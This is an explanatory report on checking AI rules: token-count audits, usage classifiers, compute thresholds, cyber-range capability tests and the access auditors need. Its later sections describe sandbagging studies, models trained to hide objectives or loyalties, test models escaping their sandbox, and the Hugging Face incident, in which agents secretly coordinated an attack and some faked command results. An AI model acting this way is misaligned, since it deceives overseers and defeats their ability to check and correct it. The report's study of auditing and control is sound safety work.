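Here *λ* is a small weight that the auditor chooses in advance. If the provider is honest, *E* averages zero and the score has no tendency to rise. The auditor accuses the provider if the score passes 20. An honest provider has at most a 1-in-20 chance of reaching that level, however long the audit lasts.

If the provider pads its counts, the score grows exponentially. For one small model, the researchers set *λ* at 0.07. Ignoring random variation, a provider that overstated each reply's count by three tokens would multiply its score by 1.21 with every reply and pass 20 after 16 replies. If it overstated each count by one token, it would pass 20 after 45 replies.

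The researchers tested the method on simulated providers running three small open-weight models. They audited each honest provider 150 times and never accused one falsely. They caught the dishonest providers within about 70 replies. The experiments did not include a commercial provider or a large proprietary model.

This test requires the model's next-token probabilities, so black-box access isn't enough. Anyone can calculate these for an open-weight model, but the owner of a closed model would have to supply them or let the auditor run the model in a controlled setting. The researchers believe any effective audit of this kind needs some access to the model, though they hope access to the tokenizer alone might eventually be enough.

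The test is less useful to a tax authority, because it checks for overstated token counts and a levy gives companies a reason to understate them. A company evading the tax could also leave whole requests out of its return, which an auditor can't discover by checking the token counts of individual replies. Customers' invoices would help more, because a provider that bills for 10 billion tokens and declares 6 billion has to explain the difference.

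### Sorting conversations by task

None of these counts shows what people use AI for. Providers can find out by having another AI system read the conversations. Anthropic described its method, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts and checks the remaining descriptions for private information, so analysts see topics and totals, not individual chats. In a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

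OpenAI published a comparable study with academic economists, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in September 2025. Software removed personal details from a sample of messages and then classified them, so that no researcher read users' chats. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in a year. The researchers tested the classifiers against people's judgements on a public set of chats and found closer agreement on whether a message concerned work than on its topic. The study covered only consumer accounts, so it would have missed a retailer that used the model through an API.

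A classifier that is accurate enough to measure common tasks can be too inaccurate to measure rare ones. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations concern hiring, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both hiring and everything else. It correctly labels 950 hiring conversations but also mislabels 4,950 others as hiring. The provider would report that 5.9% of conversations concern hiring when the true share is 1%. A statistician who knows the error rates can correct the total, but about five in six of the conversations labelled as hiring would still be about something else. A regulator could use the labels to decide where to look, but not as proof that a particular customer broke a rule.

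The choice of categories also affects the result. If a provider has a category for "summarising documents" but none for "evaluating job applicants", the retailer's requests may be counted as summarising. A regulator that depends on these figures should set the categories itself and test the classifier on examples that the provider has not seen.

### Who may see the logs

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, so monitoring their requests raises privacy concerns. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether laws such as the EU's data-protection regulation allow monitoring detailed enough to enforce rules. Röttger and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only whether someone used a model, but their figures can't support rules about which tasks are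 permitted.

Giving regulators only totals protects users better, but it has two drawbacks. The regulator must trust the provider's classifier, since it can't compare the labels with the conversations. And a system that discards small groups to protect privacy will also discard rare uses. If five people ask for help with a pathogen, the system may leave their conversations out of the statistics, just as it might if they were discussing a rare disease.

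An auditor could run a regulator-approved classifier on a random sample of conversations, on the provider's premises, and take away only the totals and error rates. Someone would still have to read a few conversations, under strict confidentiality, to check the classifier. Hardware that proves which program ran might eventually reduce the need for this.

The privacy problem is easier to avoid in hiring. The retailer knows what its system does, so the law can require it to declare the task. A regulator can then check the declaration against the retailer's recruitment records without searching millions of people's chats. This works for identifiable businesses with legal duties, but not for an anonymous person asking for help with a crime.

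### What providers can already do

Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI while people use it, including token accounting, customer identification, output filters and limits on how many requests an account can make. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already had the underlying technology in commercial use. For example, all four providers in the study counted tokens for each request and could trace requests to an account.

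Ansari also rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine four roles with three levels of capability. Ansari rated 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but none adequate against a highly capable state that runs a model itself. Only three were rated partly effective against such a state: secure hardware that attests what it ran, cryptographic signatures on an AI agent's actions, and rate limits. The rating for rate limits is hard to justify, since a state that uses its own computers doesn't have to go through anyone else's rate limit.

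The count of 15 is a fairly reliable guide to what companies sell. It rests on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, dated May 2026. Ansari searched the documents for keywords and did not read them all in full; Amazon's user guide alone runs to about 4,800 pages. But a technology counts as "in production" if a company uses it for some purpose, usually billing or preventing abuse, even if outsiders can't verify the results.

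The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater, an engineer who had not worked on the project before, independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms for readiness. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on a four-point scale for the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven items, one changed rating would move the 0.74 by about 0.13.

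Nobody repeated the ratings against adversaries, so those exact numbers are less reliable. But the finding about states doesn't depend much on them, because most of the mechanisms need the operator to keep honest records or leave its controls switched on, and a government running a model in its own data centre can refuse to do either.

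## Setting and checking limits on capability

A capability limit applies to the model itself, so it can bind a developer before anyone outside the company has used the model. Measuring usage, by contrast, requires watching what people do with it. Lawmakers mostly write capability limits as numerical thresholds on a proxy for ability, nearly always training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. AI companies more often name an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network, and test whether the model has it.

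### Triggers and caps

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, made developers report training above 10²⁶ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure. None of these thresholds prohibits anything by itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value.

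Company policies work similarly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework in which a dangerous ability triggers stronger security and tighter release controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that these frameworks and the compute laws contain little about which customers may then use the ability.

Actual caps appear mainly in proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to threaten human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers could train existing models further, but only up to 10²³ FLOP. Some developers had already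 exceeded the main cap. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

*How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre's chapter in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a much higher cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. It would also limit a system's speed to 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the full output of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Treaty drafters' proposed caps differ by a factor of up to 10,000. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals from 10²¹ FLOP, in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), to 10²⁵, by the campaign group PauseAI.

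### Counting the operations

For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a guess and four more to work out the adjustments. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's line and below California's.

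The formula covers only the first stage of training, a single pass through the training text. Those who set early thresholds assumed that this stage used about 99% of the computing. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the later stages at 10% to 20%. Training runs also fail partway and restart, and developers use other models to write synthetic data, artificial text for the new model to learn from. The table shows how these factors could affect an invented model.

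| Work | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First training stage | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 7.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Fine-tuning and other later stages | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Work repeated after a failed run | 0.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Writing synthetic data | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 11.0 × 10²⁵ |

This model crosses a 10²⁶ line only if the law counts synthetic data.

A drafter can settle some of these questions in the text. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards good results. Aguirre's full essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), also counts the preparation of fine-tuning data. If a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, the essay adds the larger model's training to the total. Because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, the treaty draft counts the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit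 format, whichever is higher.

A computing threshold is harder to apply to a model that keeps learning from its users after release. Its training never ends, so counting all its later computing would eventually put even a modest model over the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design below the threshold. The law would have to specify whether the new model inherits the old one's status, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work.

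Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer all these questions. But two states might answer them differently, so the same model would be regulated in one and exempt in the other, and developers would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold. Regulators would then need to audit training, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU Act nor the US order established an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report.

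### Thinking time and o1-mini

California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a computing cost of over $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model that works through a problem in text before it answers. The same model often does better when given more time to reason. OpenAI also released o1-mini, which was far smaller but beat many leading models at coding and mathematics.

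Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, while experts disagree about o1. They infer the conclusion about o1-mini from its size, because OpenAI had not published its training compute. The model's coding skill matters because such skill is closely tied to hacking, one of the dangers the bill was meant to address.

Ansari found that none of the three compute regimes he compared counted thinking time, which is part of inference. He suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ if the model can reason for longer or try many answers. These figures are illustrative, but a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be a factor of ten below the EU's threshold.

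Counting inference compute toward the limit would be awkward. After the developer releases a model, the customer often chooses how much compute it uses to answer, so the same model could exceed the limit on one question but not on the next.

### Why lawmakers use compute anyway

A regulator who wants to act before a model is trained can measure little besides computing power. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what the trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that beforehand. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called such predictions "a fun guessing game". But a developer knows roughly how much computing power it has planned and paid for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore defends compute thresholds as an objective measure that allows early intervention.

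The largest training runs are also hard to hide. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) notes that one H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town. He is less sure that governments could find small data centres.

A high threshold also exempts most companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can train frontier models, and each can do so only once or twice a year. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would regulate large developers as companies, say that nobody has found a better technical property of models to use as a trigger for regulation.

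These arguments support using compute as a first filter to choose whose models a regulator should examine. If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary testing. If it misses a dangerous one, a regulator with the power to designate models individually, as the European Commission has, can add it later. Mistakes in setting a cap do more harm, because the law then either stops useful work or permits the danger it was meant to prevent.

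Any fixed number also goes out of date, for two opposite reasons. The compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so they grow tenfold in roughly 20 months, and a line drawn around one generation soon covers ordinary products. Meanwhile, better methods have cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now would need only 10²² after

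log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

The treaty would require no approval for a training run below 10²² operations, which sixteen H100 chips, costing about $500,000 in 2025, can do in about a week. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which is much more intrusive than a cap on computing. The EU has a milder remedy, since the Commission can update the 10²⁵ figure without a new law.

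### Testing for an ability

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually test a finished model. The developers work out how the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for that harm, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, they take an agreed action, such as delaying release.

Testing a model gives only a lower bound on what it can do. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, extra tools, further training or more time. A capable model can also fail by chance. If a model can break into a network on 5% of attempts, the chance that it fails ten tests in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it would probably look safe, but a criminal who made 100 attempts would have about a 99% chance of at least one success.

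Testers may also choose the wrong tasks. They might test whether a model can write new malicious software, assuming an attacker would need it, when the model could break in with stolen passwords. Barnett and Thiergart think experts can plausibly cover the routes a human criminal would take, but see no way to justify the same confidence about an AI system acting on its own. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, or recognise that it is being tested.

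To anticipate a dangerous ability in models that do not exist yet, developers look for a precursor, a lesser ability that should appear first. This works only if there is a gap between the two and the developer tests often enough to stop within it. Barnett and Thiergart found no method for predicting whether there would be a gap or how large it would be.

The paper proposes that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that development stop if outside experts find the justification inadequate. The first requirement would be useful and take little effort. The second is close to a ban on advanced AI, because the paper argues that developers can't currently justify several of the assumptions.

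### The UK's hardest hacking test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, which tests whether a model can find its own way through a company network where the designers planted no route.

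In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the cyber range took five months to design, build and secure. Two OpenAI models beat it the first time AISI tested them.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

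Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Evaluators can no longer use the range to rank the strongest models by whether they succeed, only by how quickly and cheaply they do it. A statute that named a particular test could become outdated in the same way before it took effect.

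AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Disabling the safeguards is the right choice when testing for a capability limit, because the limit concerns what a model can do if someone gets past them. The conditions also favoured the models because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

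AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" under the company's Preparedness Framework. A model can reach that level in two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Results from one simulated network can't establish the first ability, but they are reasonable evidence of the second.

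In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and said OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections in response. The rating did not stop the release. A legislator who wanted the threshold to work as a cap would have to write that into law and specify who decides when a model has crossed it.

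### Removing an ability in training

Safeguards like OpenAI's give little protection once a company publishes a model's weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot tried another method in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes as the company's most capable open-weight model. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data.

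In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that filtering out the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the score rose by 48 points instead of 57.5, and the filtering removed about a sixth of the gain.

This is probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming. Moonshot says the model rivals the best American ones at coding, and a system that can find and fix a fault in a program has most of what it needs to exploit one. A law that capped the hacking score at 50% would probably have forced Moonshot to make the model worse at legitimate work too. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on the missing material, much of which is public.

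Filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. It may work better for dangerous knowledge that overlaps less with everyday skills, which may include some laboratory methods for handling pathogens. A rule could still require developers to filter and to report scores before and after, without assuming that filtering alone makes a model safe.

### Acting early against a crude measure

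The main argument for capability limits is that they can stop a developer before a catastrophe or an irreversible release of weights. They also apply to models that a company uses only internally. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, where it makes sense to brake before anyone can see the edge. The comparison is persuasive if AI development is heading towards a catastrophe, but someone who doubts that will mainly see the medicines and software lost because of the limits.

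Those losses are hard to avoid because most powerful abilities are dual-use. Scher contrasts AI with nuclear technology, where weapons have a clearly dangerous purpose and power stations do not. With AI, the same improvements tend to increase both usefulness and danger. A rule on outputs can punish harmful uses of an ability while allowing legitimate ones, but a cap on the ability restricts both.

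A compute limit also risks regulating what is easy to count rather than capability itself. Developers might link many smaller models, each below the cap. The public would then believe that progress had paused, while AI capabilities grew almost as fast as before. Smaller, more specialised components might be somewhat safer, so the limit could still do some good.

### Limiting autonomy instead

Some proposals focus on how independently a system acts. Aguirre sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would make their developers strictly liable, meaning liable for harm even if they had taken care. Developers of systems that lack one of the three, such as self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, could qualify for ordinary liability. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has suggested restrictions specifically on agents.

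It is hard to define an agent in words that a developer can apply. A sensible definition would depend on how far ahead a system's goals extend. Drexler's bounded services have no goal beyond their current task, while a riskier system might act now to gain an advantage next year. A ban on memory would make long plans difficult, because a system that forgets everything after each task can hardly pursue one. But it would also cover almost every useful product, since even a simple chatbot has to keep track of what it has already written.

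Researchers have suggested technical measures, such as penalising a system for actions that change what it could achieve later. A careful developer might use such a penalty well, but a regulator would have to guess the right size for each system and would struggle to confirm that the developer had applied it as intended. A trusted AI model could instead read a new system's code and answer fixed questions about how far ahead the system's goals reach. This check would be quick for plainly safe systems, but the model might give no clear answer, or miss the danger in code written to fool it.

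An agent's permissions are easier to regulate than its goals. An inspector can check whether a system can spend money, create accounts or run for a week without approval, since somebody chose these settings. But rules about permissions restrict a system's tasks rather than its capabilities. They can't prevent a capable model from exceeding its permissions, as OpenAI's test models did when they broke out of their sandbox.

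### How checkable each rule is

| Rule | Evidence | When it exists | Main way to miss a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output rule | A sample of outputs | Mostly after use begins | The harm is rare or invisible in the output |
| Task rule | Records of use | After use begins | The company gives the task another name |
| Compute limit | Training plans, chip and power records | Before and during training | A small model has the dangerous ability |
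| Limit on a tested ability | Results of repeated attempts | During or after training | Testers fail to draw the ability out |

Testers measure a model's abilities by examining its outputs, so they do not necessarily need to read its weights, but they do need more access than a customer has. AISI needed a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which OpenAI could have refused to supply. Testers may also need to train the model further to find its full ability.

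A developer can use complete records to show that it stayed below a compute limit, but staying below the limit is weak evidence of whether the model is dangerous. An ability limit has the opposite weakness, because testers can prove a breach with one successful attack but cannot prove compliance with any number of failed ones. They can use a random sample of answers to set an upper bound on the error rate in ordinary use, but they cannot randomly sample everything a skilled attacker might try.

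Limits based on compute still require inspection. Under the treaty draft, a developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to report all its training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would then have to give written approval on site, after checking that the code used only permitted methods.

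## Inspecting the model itself, and what inspection finds

A company can give an inspector more or less access to a model. Someone investigating why a retailer's hiring software marks down applicants with employment gaps might see only the scores, or might also get the model's weights, its training data and time with the engineers.

### Levels of access

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can now do |
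|---|---|
| **Outputs** | Compare scores for matched CVs, and try by hand to make the model misbehave |
| **Word probabilities:** how likely the model rated each possible next token | See near misses, such as a score of 72 that was almost a 45 |
| **Activations:** the numbers the model calculates while it processes an input | Test whether the model has worked out an applicant's sex from a CV that doesn't state it |
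| **Weights** | Calculate which changes to an input would do most to cause a failure, and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities |
| **Training data and documents** | Trace a bias to its source, and see what the company's own tests found |
| **Staff** | Ask why the company made a choice, and which records exist |

Auditors often read activations with a probe, a small classifier they train to recognise a pattern in them. To test whether the model encodes an applicant's sex, they would run CVs from men and women through it and train the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. If the probe succeeds on new CVs, the activations contain information about sex, although the model may not use it in the score.

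A company can grant some of these kinds of access and refuse others. It might hand over documents but not the weights, or let an auditor train the model remotely but not copy it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes who usually has access to what after an incident. The developer has everything, while a business like the retailer has its logs and its instructions to the model, but not the weights. An outside regulator has only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour unless the developer cooperates.

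### The argument that outputs are not enough

In January 2024, outside audits of the leading models mostly relied on black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this limits what auditors can find. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they can't show that a fault is absent. They can't tell whether a model is safe or whether a separate filter is catching its bad answers. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

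Auditors who have a model's weights can calculate how each small change to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, and keep the changes that work, rather than guess which inputs will cause trouble. Casper and colleagues note that researchers used open models to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret. Auditors can also test a model by training it further, because a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training and show what it could do without it.

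Their most ambitious claim is that a model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. Asking it questions can reveal examples of pandering, but can't show that it never panders. If no probe could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would have nothing to base the pandering on. The reasoning is sound, but a probe can also fail because the auditor built it badly.

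*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. It argues that black-box tests show how the system actually behaves, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, but neither establishes how much more an auditor would find with a given kind of access, which researchers have since tried to measure.

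### Looking for planted faults

Researchers test auditors on models with planted faults, so that they know what the auditors should find. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to black-box access did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but the evidence comes from only one model and four teams, and it doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

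The results were less encouraging in a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). In this contest at the UK AI Security Institute, auditors had to identify models that hid their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. The auditors misjudged most of the models, even after examining activations and training the models further. Probes gave better clues than the outputs did, but also raised false alarms. Further training reliably restored the hidden abilities, but it was less useful for proving that a model had hidden anything, because it sometimes improved honest models too.

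*AuditBench* repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in each of 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. With the best tool, a second AI system wrote many different openings, which the model continued as plain text outside the chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model.

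Tools that read or altered activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

These results weaken the claim that auditors need access to a model's internals, but they depend on how the researchers planted the faults. The plain-text tool worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, and no tool helped much with the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations. Real faults may not resemble those planted in either way. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that black-box audits missed a model's hidden loyalty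 unless the auditors knew whom it served. The plain-text tool needs more access than a customer's chat window provides, so a law that grants "black-box access" should specify whether auditors may bypass the chat format.

Testing outputs may be enough to audit simpler models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in 24 models that use 25 facts about stroke patients to predict how they will fare. GPT-6 Astra could only request predictions from the models, yet it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A script without any AI found all 24 flaws, though its authors knew what kinds to look for. Two of the study's unflawed models were neural networks, and seeing their weights barely improved GPT-6 Astra's description of them.

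The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, raised many false or trivial alarms. It reported 1,089 problems that a program could check, and 60% failed the check. Most of those were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 were not in the model. A regulator using such an auditor would need to check each finding before acting on it. A hiring tool that scores 25 facts about each applicant would be about as easy to query as the audited model. One that reads whole CVs accepts far more varied inputs, so its outputs would be harder to test thoroughly.

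### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho asked how much an auditor gains from more access, data or computing power. They trained probes for three audits and varied all three resources together, using the size of the probe as the measure of computing power. They opened each model one hidden layer (a stage of calculation between input and output) at a time, starting from the output.

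| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | How far apart are the model's average decisions for two groups? | Did the company return the model's answer to a different input? | Is this reply a lie? |
| **Models** | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba |
| **Access** | Decision, raw score, three hidden layers | Decision, raw score, three hidden layers | Text, word probabilities, six hidden layers |
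| **Data** | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies |
| **Probe size** | 500 to 200,000 weights | 500 to 100,000 weights | About 1,200 to 30,000 weights |

One measure of fairness is the gap between groups' selection rates, which is 0.10 if a retailer selects 30% of men and 20% of women. More queries cut the average error in estimating such gaps by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access to the model cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs. An auditor checking a hiring rule on selection rates should ask for more applicants' results before asking for the weights.

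In the manipulation test, the auditor submits one applicant and the company secretly returns the model's answer for a similar applicant who got the opposite decision. Detection is scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen honest answer, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the yes-or-no decision stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and access to the one nearest the input added 0.05.

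Access was therefore decisive, but it didn't guarantee detection. The fake answers came with genuine activations from the other applicant, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe would catch a company that invented the activations too.

To test whether a probe could detect lies, the researchers used a model's replies to simple factual questions, such as whether Bishkek is a city. They told the model to deceive in some conversations and to answer truthfully in others, but the probe had no access to these instructions. The first hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035.

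Goyal and colleagues describe the trade-off between resources as an exchange rate. They draw curves connecting combinations of resources that work equally well. The table gives some of the points behind their lie-detection curves for the largest probe.

| Model | Replies to learn from | Text and word probabilities | Plus one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100 | 0.691 | 0.849 |
| Mistral | 1,000 | 0.856 | 0.948 |
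| Mistral | 3,000 | 0.883 | 0.961 |
| Qwen | 100 | 0.701 | 0.983 |
| Qwen | 1,000 | 0.843 | 0.995 |
| Qwen | 3,000 | 0.884 | 0.996 |

For Mistral, 1,000 replies without access to a hidden layer worked about as well as 100 replies with it (0.856 against 0.849), so a company that refused to reveal the layer could offer ten times as many replies instead. For Qwen, Alibaba's model, even 3,000 replies without the layer did worse than 100 with it. A regulator can't assume that the number of extra replies that makes up for a missing layer in one model will be enough in another.

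The lie detectors also failed to generalize to new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind they were trained on to 0.67 on others, such as denying knowledge of a dangerous subject. For one kind of lie, two of the models scored no better than chance. Some of the probes may have learned to detect an instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. Training on more data often made them worse at detecting new kinds of lie.

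The fairness and manipulation results come from classifiers with five inputs and fewer than 900 weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a large language model. The reasoning about averages should still hold for larger models, but the exact numbers may not. The study also didn't measure what access to weights or training data would add to access to activations. Better probes might need fewer resources. The study's practical lesson for drafters is to specify the number of queries and the supporting data, along with the level of access, separately for each kind of audit.

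### The investigation at OpenAI

The experiments above test auditors on faults that researchers planted. In summer 2026, outsiders had to investigate a real fault after OpenAI's test models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep its AI agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

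California's incident-reporting rules did not cover the breach, so outside investigators had to agree on terms of access with OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions they had agreed to answer. These covered which models took part, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, whether they hid what they were doing or worked together, and whether the test had contributed to the breach.

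OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. They also questioned nine researchers. This was much more than an ordinary customer could see and enough to reconstruct most of what happened. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

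But the investigators lacked even black-box access to the model behind about 95% of the agents, an internal research prototype that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company never intended to release. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. With access to staff and records, the investigators could read an agent's stated reasons for joining the attack, but they couldn't change its instructions and run it again to see whether it would still join.

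Many records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits supplied by OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught mistakes in its analysis, expected there were others and could not rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the records also contained command results that an agent had faked. The fakes they found were small and obvious, but more convincing ones would have been harder to notice.

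OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators could say publicly whether they thought anything important was missing, and they said nothing was, apart from the cuts they had marked. This is a useful safeguard, but readers still have to trust the investigators.

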